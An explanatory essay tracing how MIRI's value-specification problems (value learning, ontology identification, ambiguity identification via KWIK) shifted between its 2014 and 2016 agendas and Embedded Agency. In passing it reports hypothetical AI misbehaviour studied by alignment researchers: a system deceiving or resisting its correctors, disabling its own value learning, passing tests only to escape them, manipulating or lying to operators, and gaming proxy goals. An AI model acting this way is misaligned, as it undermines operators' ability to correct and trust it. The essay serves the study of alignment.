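# How value specification left MIRI's agent foundations agenda

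## The two problems: building an agent that pursues a goal, and choosing the goal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any human. In December 2014 it published a technical research agenda with three challenges, one of which was how to give such a system the right goals. In 2018, "Embedded Agency", by MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, presented the institute's foundational research in a new form, in which goals no longer had their own heading.

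MIRI split up the value specification heading in stages. In July 2016 it launched a second agenda, for machine learning, and moved several of the goal problems into it. The announcement, *New paper* (2016), included a chart that sorted the topics of both agendas under reliability and tolerance of error, with no third heading for values. *2017 in review* (2018) reports that MIRI put less work into the second agenda during 2017 and that the researchers on it left for other projects. By December 2017 MIRI had filed the problem of learning what to value under "robust delegation", the question of how one agent can trust another to pursue its goals. The problem was still there in 2018, with part of a chapter to itself.

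MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded it. MIRI says it took its present name in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute and wrote its early work on goals. Nate Soares wrote the 2014 agenda with Benja Fallenstein and is now MIRI's president (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

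### A cooking robot and a cat

MIRI's 2016 announcement gives the example of a household robot that has to make dinner but finds the fridge nearly empty and a cat in the kitchen. The example separates two engineering problems, both of which must be solved for the robot to make an acceptable meal. The first is building a robot that is good at pursuing whatever goal it has. It must predict what the oven will do, choose among plans, and keep working towards dinner in a kitchen that its programmers never saw. Without these abilities, it burns the rice. The second problem is giving the robot the right goal, so that it doesn't treat the cat as an ingredient. Better planning doesn't solve this problem, because a robot with the wrong goal would only cook the cat sooner.

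In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) considered systems smarter than their operators, which people may be unable to switch off as they could a kitchen robot. They argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system with the wrong goal would have an incentive to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it.

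Their three challenges follow from this. The first, highly reliable agent design, is to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given. The second, value specification, is to specify goals that are beneficial. The third, error tolerance, is to make sure that the agent cooperates with its programmers when they find mistakes, since the first version will contain some. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, where "reliably" corresponds to the first challenge and "beneficial" to the second.

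The same division shows up in the standard mathematics of decision-making. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. A world-model is the agent's internal picture of its surroundings, from which it predicts what its actions would lead to. The textbook agent combines the two and takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

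EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability, according to the world-model, that *o* will happen if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome.

Choosing the goal means choosing U. Building the agent means making sense of everything else in the line, which Soares and Fallenstein thought only looked easy. The builder has to specify which possible worlds the model covers, how likely each is before the agent has seen anything, and which actions count as available. The builder also has to say what "if the agent does *a*" means for a program that runs on a computer inside the world it is reasoning about, and that will in fact do only one thing. The main attraction of treating values as a separate subject is that one can study all of these questions without specifying the agent's goal.

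The two problems are less separate than the formula makes them look, because U takes descriptions of outcomes as its input, and those descriptions come from the world-model. A rule against cooking cats does nothing unless some part of the robot's model represents cats, and keeps representing them as the model changes with experience. Whether values can wait until the theory of agents is finished depends a good deal on how hard it is to connect them to the model and keep them connected.

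Soares did not expect anyone to write U by hand. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compared the task to recognising a cat in a video. Writing down rules that pick out cats is difficult if not impossible, yet programmers can build a system that learns to do it from examples. Value learning is the same move with goals: the system infers what to value from data, and nobody hands it a finished goal. (Value specification is the wider term. It covers any way of ensuring that a system ends up with the goals its makers should want it to have.)

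Intelligence alone does not solve the problem. Soares pointed out that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives anyway. Similarly, a machine could work out exactly what its makers meant and have no motive to do it, so the designers have to build that motive in.

### Ideas about goals before 2014

Yudkowsky had proposed a goal for a superintelligent system ten years before the agenda. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky therefore separates Fred's decision, box A, from his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

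The proposal is to do this for everybody at once. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to lean towards inaction, requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the young system should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down.

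In his essay on what goal to choose, Yudkowsky divides the work into three parts. The easiest is keeping a goal fixed in a system that rewrites itself, which he considers relatively straightforward in theory. Choosing something nice for the system to do is harder, and the hardest part is designing a framework for goals that does not wipe out humanity by default. He complains that the choice of goal draws all the attention because it is the easiest part to argue about, just as it is easier to explain why you want to fly to London than to explain a Boeing 747.

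The hard part, as Yudkowsky described it, included difficulties with values. One of his examples is an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Eleven years later Soares discussed nearly the same failure, with cheap animatronic figures that mimic happy people, and treated it as a problem of value learning. The boundary between the two problems had moved. In 2004 "choosing the goal" meant the philosophical question of what to ask for, and getting that goal into the machine, rather than some crude stand-in, counted as part of the engineering. MIRI's papers of 2014 and 2015 put both under values. A claim that MIRI thought goals were the easy part, or the hard part, is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which of these two meanings is intended.

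Yudkowsky considered the 2004 proposal obsolete almost as soon as it was published, according to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the community site that grew out of his blog posts. The entry's two main objections are that such a program would be very difficult to implement and that human values may not converge, however long they are extrapolated. The second seems more serious because better engineering would not help. Yudkowsky's only protection against it is the instruction to fail visibly and safely when people's extrapolated wishes do not cohere.

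Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) criticises reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by collecting rewards. LessWrong's *Value Learning* traces the idea of value learning to this paper. A reinforcement learning agent has one goal, to maximise the reward it expects, and humans don't share that goal. A cooking robot of this kind would pursue the reward signal, and would make dinner only as long as that was the best way to get it.

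Dewey's alternative, the value learner, starts out not knowing its utility function. It considers many candidates, weights each by its probability given the evidence, and takes the action that scores best on the weighted average. In symbols:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | *a*) × [ Σ P(U | *h*) × U(*h*) ]

Here *h* is a whole history of the agent's actions and observations, the outer sum runs over the possible histories, and the inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions. The designers no longer have to supply U, as they did in the earlier formula. They instead supply P(U | *h*), a rule for what counts as evidence about U. This rule may well be easier to write down, but somebody still has to choose it, and a bad rule leads to a bad goal just as surely as a bad U does. For example, if the robot's rule treats an empty plate as proof of a good dinner, the robot will learn to value empty plates.

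*Superintelligence 21*, one of a series of notes for an online reading group, compares this to helping a friend when you do not know what she needs. You act on your best guess and try to find out more as you go. But you already want to help her, and designers would have to build that motivation into a machine.

The group was reading *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which has two chapters on the subject, one on each side of the line that had shifted since 2004. "Acquiring values" covers the value-loading problem of how to get any values into a machine. No designer can list every possible world and assign each a value, so the values have to be loaded less directly. The next chapter, "Choosing the criteria for choosing", assumes this problem is solved and asks which values to load. Bostrom proposes indirect normativity, which leaves the system to find out what people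 truly want, since they may not know themselves.

In a later version of their agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a system that would reason about the conclusions its operators would reach if they had more information and more time to think. This clearly resembles Fred and his boxes. They judged that the problems were still largely philosophy and not yet technical research. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) counted coherent extrapolated volition among the candidates for a first-best solution, but warned that such solutions might be very difficult to implement and looked for a less ideal one that would be easier.

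Under indirect normativity, a machine works out human values for itself, so people must first give it a sound way of reasoning. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group, lists matters that some think need settling before people hand the question to a machine, including decision theory and the prior probabilities a reasoner starts from. It adds that MIRI's technical work often belongs in this category. Someone who accepts the indirect approach to values thus has a reason to work on the agent first, provided the machine will act on the answer once it has found it.

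### The documents, in order

Five texts from these years carry most of the story.

- December 2014: Soares and Fallenstein publish *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, with a section on values. In July 2016 MIRI announced a new title that begins "Agent Foundations", and the phrase became its name for its theoretical research on reasoning and decision-making.
- July 2016: Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight research topics on value specification and error tolerance. MIRI often shortens the title to AAMLS.
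- December 2017: MIRI (2017), in a fundraising post, divides its recent agent foundations work into four categories and places value learning and most of the 2016 agenda under robust delegation.
- Autumn 2018: Demski and Garrabrant release "Embedded Agency", on agents that are part of the world they reason about; the chapter *Robust Delegation* appears on 4 November. A rewritten version, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), *Embedded Agency*, followed early the next year, and both authors substantially updated every version in August 2020, as MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page records.
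- 28 November 2018: MIRI publishes its late review of 2017, with its own account of why it reduced work on the 2016 agenda.

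## 2014 and 2015: value problems in MIRI's first technical agenda

Values take up little more than one page of the 2014 agenda. Soares and Fallenstein devoted about six of its eleven pages of text to highly reliable agent design, which they divided into four topics. Realistic world-models is about how an agent can learn about, and act in, a world that contains the agent itself. Decision theory is about what makes one action better than another for such an agent. Logical uncertainty covers reasoning about things one could work out in principle but has not had time to, such as the result of a long calculation. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is about how an agent can have grounds to trust a successor smarter than itself. Error tolerance and values got one topic each.

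Soares and Fallenstein also set off individual open problems from the main text and labelled each one "technical" or "philosophical". Agent design has eight technical problems, error tolerance has three, and values has three as well as the only philosophical problem. They called a solution to value learning vital, so these counts don't rank the topics by importance. They thought agent design offered the most questions that anyone could work on at the time, and one of their tests for choosing topics was whether immediate progress was possible. Six papers support the agenda, one per topic, and they list Soares as the sole author of the ones on values and world-models.

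The agenda exists in two versions. In the first, the value section is titled "The Value Learning Problem". In the later one, Soares and Fallenstein renamed it "Value Specification", which fits the question in their introduction (how to specify beneficial goals) and leaves room for answers other than learning. The section covers the same problems in both versions, in the same order and in nearly the same words.

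Taken together, the smaller edits do not make values less important. In the first version, the benefit of a system depends "entirely" on whether it gets appropriate goals, and the later version omits "entirely". But a footnote that first described a solution to value learning as "important regardless" of one's moral philosophy was changed to call it a practical necessity. The first version's closing discussion also includes the direct question of whether alignment research shouldn't focus mainly on constraining AI systems or on value learning. The later version reduces this to a remark that a "more intuitive" set of problems might put more weight on those two topics.

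### Understanding the goal and pursuing it

Both versions introduce the value problem with a system whose task is to cure cancer. It succeeds by stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, and kidnapping test subjects. The operators wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but the goal "cure cancer" doesn't specify what counts as bad, which depends on culture and on shared knowledge that people rarely state.

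Soares and Fallenstein argue that even if a system clever enough to cure cancer noticed that nobody wanted the kidnappings, noticing would not be enough to stop it. They support this with the same comparison to natural selection and contraceptives that Soares used in 2015. The system must be "explicitly constructed to pursue" the intended goals in the first version, which becomes "somehow be deliberately constructed" to do so in the later one. Neither version contains a method for constructing such a system.

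The contraceptive example shows that a mind can understand what shaped it without caring about it. It is much weaker evidence of how likely this is in a machine, because nothing taught humans what natural selection was favoring, whereas designers can train a system directly on their intentions. The authors themselves warned against treating natural selection as a person. They assumed that a sufficiently capable machine would understand human intentions, and the open problem was how to make that understanding govern what the machine does.

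### Why not write a better goal?

If "cure cancer" leaves out too much, the obvious remedy is to add what is missing. Soares took up this idea in *The Value Learning Problem*, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced on 29 January 2015 as the last of the six supporting papers. (It had a fairly long life. A workshop on ethics and AI accepted a revised version in 2016, and Demski and Garrabrant cite it as a chapter of a book on AI safety.)

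Soares began with two goals that other researchers had seriously proposed. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an agent would be curious and creative if it sought out observations that it could not yet predict but could quickly learn to compress. Soares pointed out an easier way for the agent to score well. It could build devices that encrypt very regular data, watch a long stream of what looks like noise, and then have the devices reveal the key. The whole stream would become compressible at once, so the agent would score well without discovering or creating anything.

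The other proposal, made by Bill Hibbard in 2001, was to train a simple system to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then build an intelligent system that acts to maximise recognised happiness. Soares asked the reader to picture the possible outcomes along three axes, which are the number of human-shaped things showing happiness, their average size and their moral importance. Almost all human experience lies in one small region of this space, where these things are about two metres tall and are people. Hibbard's goal depends only on the number of happy-looking things. A fixed amount of material makes a thousand times as many figures if each has a thousandth of a person's mass, so the system would score highest by making tiny animatronics just good enough to trigger the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

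Soares compared this to linear programming, where, by a theorem, the maximum of an objective lies at a corner of the permitted region. He also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that a system optimising only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The theorem doesn't strictly apply, since goals such as Hibbard's need not be linear, and Soares claimed only that the reasons are "intuitively similar". The animatronics follow even without the theorem, provided that small figures take fewer resources to make than people and the goal doesn't mention size.

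Patching the goal does not help much. If the designers require real humans, the system can drug those humans. If they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Each patch closes one route to a higher count, and the system takes the nearest one still open. The designers also cannot be confident they have thought of every route. Soares cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillating circuit. The program used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. On a simulated board with only the features people thought relevant, it would have had to build an oscillator.

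How much this matters depends on Yudkowsky's fragility of value thesis, which holds that getting a single dimension of human values wrong could destroy nearly everything worth having. Soares assumed the thesis and left the argument for it to others. He also described building a system that does not push so hard towards any extreme as a promising way around the problem, but outside the scope of the paper.

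### The obstacles to learning values

Soares and Fallenstein concluded that a system must learn its operators' preferences and act on them, which they called the value learning problem. The section's four labelled problems are all obstacles to solving it.

**Multi-level world-models.** Unlike an image classifier, a value learner has to sort outcomes, which are whole ways the world might turn out, so it isn't obvious what programmers should attach labels to when they give it examples. If they label states of the system's world-model, the labels may become useless when the model changes. If they label observations, the system has to work out what each label is about before it can learn from it. For example, if a programmer marks a video of a finished dinner as "good", a cooking robot must work out that the label concerns the food and not the lighting.

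Soares and Fallenstein thought that this would require world-models with several levels of description. People know that a dinner is made of atoms, but they plan it in terms of rice and onions, and their preferences are mostly about things at that level. The open problem is how to build such models from sensory data in a form "amenable to ontology identification". Ontology identification means finding the things a goal refers to inside a model that describes the world in other terms. It is one of the eight problems under agent design, so the first technical problem on the values page depends on agent design work.

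**Ambiguity identification.** Suppose the training data label many scenes of happy people as good and many of needless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and a system that learns this rule would also rate Hibbard's animatronics as good. Including a few smiling dolls labeled "worthless" would help, but only someone who had already thought of the dolls would include them. Covering every dimension that matters is about as hard as writing the values down. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a system that finds the dimensions on which its data contain no information and asks its operators about each one, using cases that resemble the earlier examples but differ on that dimension. They had no algorithm for this in 2014, and work on one came in the following two years.

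Soares illustrated the danger with an old story about a program that learned to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well on pictures held back from training but badly on new ones. The empty woods had been photographed on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to measure brightness. The held-back pictures had the same difference in weather as the training set, so they could not expose the mistake. A value learner's tests could fail in the same way. Soares also warned that a system that knows its operators would disapprove of its goals may pass every test just to get out of the test environment.

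Philosophers still work on a version of this problem. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls it the value generalization problem: people care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI system must predict the rest from a limited sample. He proposes that human values have a rational structure, so a system can infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. If he is right, gaps in the data are less dangerous than the animatronics example suggests, at least where the missing value is connected to values the system has already learned. For example, a system that knew why people care about happiness might infer, without being told, that animatronic dolls do not count.

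**Operator modelling.** Asking questions works only if the system asks the right ones. Soares imagined a learner that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. It is obvious to a person that brains matter more than wind, and a system with a good model of people might already have the information to see this too. The next idea is therefore to designate part of the system's world-model as the model of the operator, extract the operator's preferences from it, and rate outcomes by those preferences. Soares called this a "do what I mean" architecture.

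The agenda requires that preferences can be extracted from the model of the operator, and that the model can become arbitrarily accurate, until it represents the operator as one part of a larger world. The second condition makes the first harder to meet. A system may start by modeling the operator as a simple reward function, which makes preferences easy to extract. As the system learns more, it models the operator as an ever-changing thing made of cells, then of atoms, then of quantum fields, and the rule for extracting preferences has to keep working throughout.

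The best starting point Soares and Fallenstein could name was inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000. The learner watches a person act and infers the reward function that person is maximising. Soares objected to versions that define the reward by what the person observes. Suppose an operator asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system could bring the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings making the operator's life more pleasant. An operator who trusts the report sees a better life in the second case, but almost nobody who knew the facts would choose it.

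There is also a risk that the system will change the operator. If its ratings depend on what the operator wants, it could raise them by making the operator want things that are easier to provide. A rule against influencing the operator wouldn't work, because every question the system asks influences the operator. Soares thought that the ability to model operators would be critical in the long run, but that it was hard to make immediate progress on it.

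**Normative uncertainty** is the only problem that Soares and Fallenstein labelled philosophical. It concerns what one ought to do when one is uncertain what one ought to do. Operators may want a machine to do what they would want if they were better people, without knowing what that is. The agenda falls back on Bostrom's indirect normativity, which leaves the system to work out what they would want.

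Soares warned that a system searching for moral arguments its operators would accept is searching for persuasive arguments, and a powerful enough search may find some that are persuasive but invalid, perhaps even ones that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. The system could resolve other ambiguities by asking the operators, but that fails here. It would have to show them an argument to find out whether they consider it valid, and if the argument is invalid but extremely persuasive, their answer is worthless. Soares also left open whose preferences should count, and mentioned children, animals, and people of the past and future.

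### A learner that prefers not to learn

Soares discussed another obstacle that the agenda had classed under error tolerance. A half-trained system might give its highest ratings to worlds full of animatronics, while its world-model correctly predicts that more training data would lower those ratings and lead it to produce fewer animatronics. If the system can remove the part of itself that learns values, its current ratings favor doing so, because that would lead to more animatronics. It would then stop learning while its ratings still badly need correcting.

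Learning values differs from learning ordinary facts. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) wrote that an agent learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to acquire new ones and whether it will try to manipulate the process. Armstrong found that the manipulation problem can be fully solved for an agent whose values are a probability distribution over utility functions, like Dewey's value learner, but warned that this design may be too restrictive. Soares and Fallenstein worried that such an agent could learn values within its framework and still have an incentive to resist changes to the framework itself if the designers had made a mistake in it. Armstrong's solution prevents manipulation of the learning process but still depends on the designers setting up the framework correctly.

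So value learning needs error tolerance during training. At the end of his paper, however, Soares wrote that the other precautions exist to prevent disaster, while value learning is what "could enable success".

### Diamonds and changing physics

The agenda's clearest example of a problem about goals comes from its work on agent design. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to the simpler programs that fit its observations, and acts to maximise a reward that arrives with those observations. Soares pointed out that such an agent would be extremely good at controlling its own inputs. If the reward depends on smiling faces in a video feed, the agent can put a photograph of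 smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. To get what they want, the designers have to score what happens in the world rather than what the agent observes.

Goals and world-models are usually stated in different terms. People's goals are about money, efficient flight paths or flourishing humans, while AIXI's model of the world is a computer program with a record of inputs and outputs. To separate this problem from philosophical questions about human values, Soares used the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which sounds perfectly precise. The score is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. The ontology identification problem is to find those atoms in the agent's model.

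*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, gives two reasons why this is hard. The designers may know exactly what diamond is but not how the agent's model represents it, or they may be wrong about what the world is made of. Soares illustrated the second reason in *The Value Learning Problem*. In his example, programmers who believe in an atomic physics without nuclei write a tool that finds carbon atoms in the system's first world-model. The system later discovers protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model contains no basic objects called atoms, so the tool finds no diamond.

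One might expect the system to stop caring about anything, but what happens is stranger. Let *p* be the probability that the system gives to nuclear physics, and *c* the score that the tool assigns to every outcome under it:

EU(*a*) = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × (expected diamond if the system does *a* in a world of basic atoms)

The first term is the same for every action, so the second term alone determines the choice, even if 1 − *p* is one in a billion. The system therefore spends its effort on the remote chance that real carbon atoms exist somewhere. The LessWrong copy of the Arbital entry *ontology identification* describes what would happen with an agent that can only represent worlds made of classical atoms. The agent's simplest explanation of quantum experiments is an enormous computer, built from atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The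 agent would then try to make diamond in the world outside that computer.

New physics is an extreme case, and according to the entry, the problem would likely appear much earlier. Even a system that only finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds has changed the terms of its model, and may lose track of its goal.

### De Blanc's corridor

Peter de Blanc worked on this problem at MIRI before it had an agenda, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. An ontology here is the set of objects and states that a model takes the world to consist of. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer well defined. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then learns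 quantum physics. He rejected defining the goal by the agent's inputs instead, for much the same reason as Soares did four years later. The inputs only stand in for changes in the world, and the agent may manipulate them.

De Blanc proposed to translate the new ontology into the old one. For each state *s* of the new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state *t* of the old model. The old utility function U₀ then yields a new one:

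U₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × U₀(*t*)

The sum runs over the old states. To find φ, de Blanc looked for two maps between the models, one in each direction. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the prediction back should give a result close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree on what the agent's sensors will show. De Blanc calculated the mismatches using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, added them up, and used a simple search program to look for the maps with the smallest total.

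De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. Then it discovers there are five. The search got stuck in several different places, but the best of ten runs produced the map below. The last column, which is not in his paper, applies the map to a different goal, standing one step short of the right end.

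| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Utility if the goal is old cell 4 | Utility if the goal is old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's own goal, the agent sensibly goes to the right end of the longer corridor. But the example is about as easy as it could be, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. Each model has exactly one state with that sensor reading, so any good map will pair those states. A goal that depends on the number of carbon atoms in a room would be harder, because a camera can't measure that number.

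In the last column, the middle cell gets half the credit because it behaves partly like one old cell and partly like another. Whether it should get half depends on what the designer wanted, but the search program decided this from the layout of the corridor. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, defined only for a certain class of models and too slow for large ones, and he hoped that others would do better. The agenda cites his paper as a reason to think that agents need explicit mechanisms for such changes, and lists the problem as open.

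### A problem on both sides of the line

There was a reasonable case for classifying ontology identification under agent design, because the problem arises for any goal about the outside world, however simple. The diamond example, for instance, involves no human values. Soares described ontology identification as the last step in specifying the problem that a real agent faces, whatever its goals.

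Yet ontology identification also appeared repeatedly among the value problems. Multi-level world-models are partly meant to solve it, and it arises again in operator modelling when the operator is represented as cells and atoms. *The Value Learning Problem* gives it a subsection. A tutorial that accompanies the Arbital entry, also titled *ontology identification*, presents it as part of the "value identification problem". MIRI's agenda and the tutorial classify the problem in opposite ways, though both use diamonds as their example.

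The entry contains the best argument for calling it a value problem. Once a diamond-making agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. Its designers' definition does not settle this. People face a similar question about chimpanzees. If being a person turns out to depend on particular brain structures and mental abilities, and chimpanzees have only some of these, then restating "person" in those terms decides how much chimpanzees matter. Someone has to make that decision, because knowing more about brains does not settle it.

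It is less clear that solving ontology identification would bring anyone closer to learning human values. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *a sketch of a value learning sovereign* argued that any method that managed to infer people's goals would probably deal with ontology identification along the way, whereas a solution to ontology identification would not help much with inferring the goals. This seems right about the hardest part of value learning, since an agent that can find every diamond in the universe still doesn't know what people want. It is a weaker objection to studying ontology identification at all, because an agent that had learned what people want could still lose track of it when its model changed.

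The Arbital entry suggests dividing the problem in two. The first task is to work out how an agent should find carbon in a nuclear model if carbon-12 were the only isotope. The second is to handle the doubtful cases, perhaps by having the agent ask its programmers. Only the first task is free of value judgements. The second also raises an ontological problem, since an agent that can no longer identify carbon atoms may also have trouble identifying its programmers.

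## 2015 and 2016: ambiguity identification as a machine-learning problem

Ambiguity identification was the value problem in the 2014 agenda closest to ordinary machine learning. A system that has learned from labelled examples should notice when those examples don't settle a new case, and ask someone. Researchers can study this with any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories), even if the categories don't involve human values. Jessica Taylor and colleagues put it first among the eight topics of the 2016 agenda. Taylor, who led the team, also chose it as the one problem to explain in mathematical detail in a conference talk that year, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*.

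In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues wanted more than the low error rate that most machine learning aims for. They wanted guarantees that a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, because in some settings one small mistake can be catastrophic.

### A parable about tanks

The agenda introduces the problem with a variant of Soares's tank story, in which the US Army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one, so this network also learns to measure brightness.

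Taylor and colleagues call this a parable, and it almost certainly never happened. They took it from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call it a "legend" in a passage quoted in the LessWrong thread *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects many versions of the story, found that they contradict each other and that none can be traced to a primary source. In some versions the network detects clouds, in others the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. The essay tentatively traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

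Some less dramatic cases have named witnesses. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told Taylor's team about a classifier in his laboratory that identified bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The laboratory had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, and the classifier was telling the bugs apart by the size of the air bubbles. The essay also quotes Marvin Minsky's recollection of a machine that could distinguish Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky noticed that the notes in a bottom corner of each page were enough to tell them apart.

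The essay argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger of biased data, and that people worried about AI should focus on systems that optimise for the wrong utility function. This is a fair point for most classifiers, but in value learning the two problems are hard to separate because the classifier's output is the goal. If a system learns "human-shaped and smiling" where its designers meant "happy", it has the wrong utility function.

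Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that could detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank under clouds, and ask about one. More photographs from the same two days wouldn't help, and neither would most standard statistical guarantees, which assume that future inputs resemble the training data. That assumption could fail if the Soviets heard about the system and started disguising their tanks, much as spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter. Conformal prediction, another established method, gives a set of possible labels for each input and can guarantee that the set contains the right one about 95% of the time. But it also requires the data to stay much the same, and Taylor and colleagues considered a 5% error rate far too high.

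### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

The closest framework was KWIK, which Li, Littman and Walsh had developed in *Knows What It Knows* (2008), mainly for reinforcement learning. A KWIK learner may answer "don't know" to any input, and somebody then tells it the right answer. Any other answer must be right, or within a small margin if the answers are numbers, and a single wrong one means the whole run fails. The learner may also say "don't know" only a limited number of times, however the inputs are chosen.

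For a finite set of hypotheses and labels without errors, the method is simple.

1. Begin with every hypothesis in the set.
2. When an input arrives, work out what each remaining hypothesis predicts.
3. If they all agree, give that answer.
4. If they disagree, say "don't know", get the correct label, and discard every hypothesis that predicted something else.

Suppose a tank classifier uses two features, the type of tank and the weather, to pick out the photographs its operators have in mind. In training, the operators label a Soviet tank in the sun "yes" and an American tank under clouds "no". Exactly four rules fit these labels.

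| Photograph | Rule: Soviet | Rule: sunny | Rule: Soviet and sunny | Rule: Soviet or sunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, sunny (in training) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| American, cloudy (in training) | no | no | no | no |
| Soviet, cloudy | yes | no | no | yes |
| American, sunny | no | yes | no | yes |

When the learner encounters a Soviet tank under clouds, the rules classify it differently, so the learner queries the operators. They care about the type of tank, so they answer "yes", which eliminates "sunny" and "Soviet and sunny". The two remaining rules still classify an American tank in the sun differently, so the learner queries the operators again. They answer "no", which leaves the learner with the correct rule without having made a mistake.

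With four hypotheses, the learner never needs more than three questions. It asks only when at least two hypotheses disagree, so each answer eliminates at least one, and it has nothing to ask once only one is left. In general, a set of |H| hypotheses needs at most |H| − 1 questions. The tank example takes only two because each answer happens to eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses. It could take three if the learner started without training data and knew only that the operators wanted exactly one of the four combinations. If it asked about one combination at a time, the operators might answer "no" three times, eliminating only one hypothesis each time.

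Li and colleagues illustrate the reduction in questions with a bar whose regulars include one troublemaker and one peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker, and the learner has to predict fights without knowing who the two are. Ten regulars can form 1,024 possible groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the learner needs at most 89 questions.

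An infinite set of hypotheses can be manageable if it has enough structure. Suppose a shopper knows that one unit each of rice, onions and fish costs 3 in total, and that the rice costs 1. Infinitely many price lists fit these facts, but in all of them the onions and fish cost 2 together. The shopper therefore knows the price of that pair, and knows that the price of onions alone is still open. When the rules are linear like this, the shopper needs to ask at most as many questions as there are unknown prices, provided the answers contain no noise.

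### What the guarantee costs

Noise increases the number of questions a KWIK learner has to ask. In Taylor's version of the game, the true answer is a probability, such as the chance that a person would call a picture a cat, but the learner gets only one person's yes or no each time it asks. To estimate a single probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, it may have to ask 185 times, according to the formula in Li and colleagues' paper.

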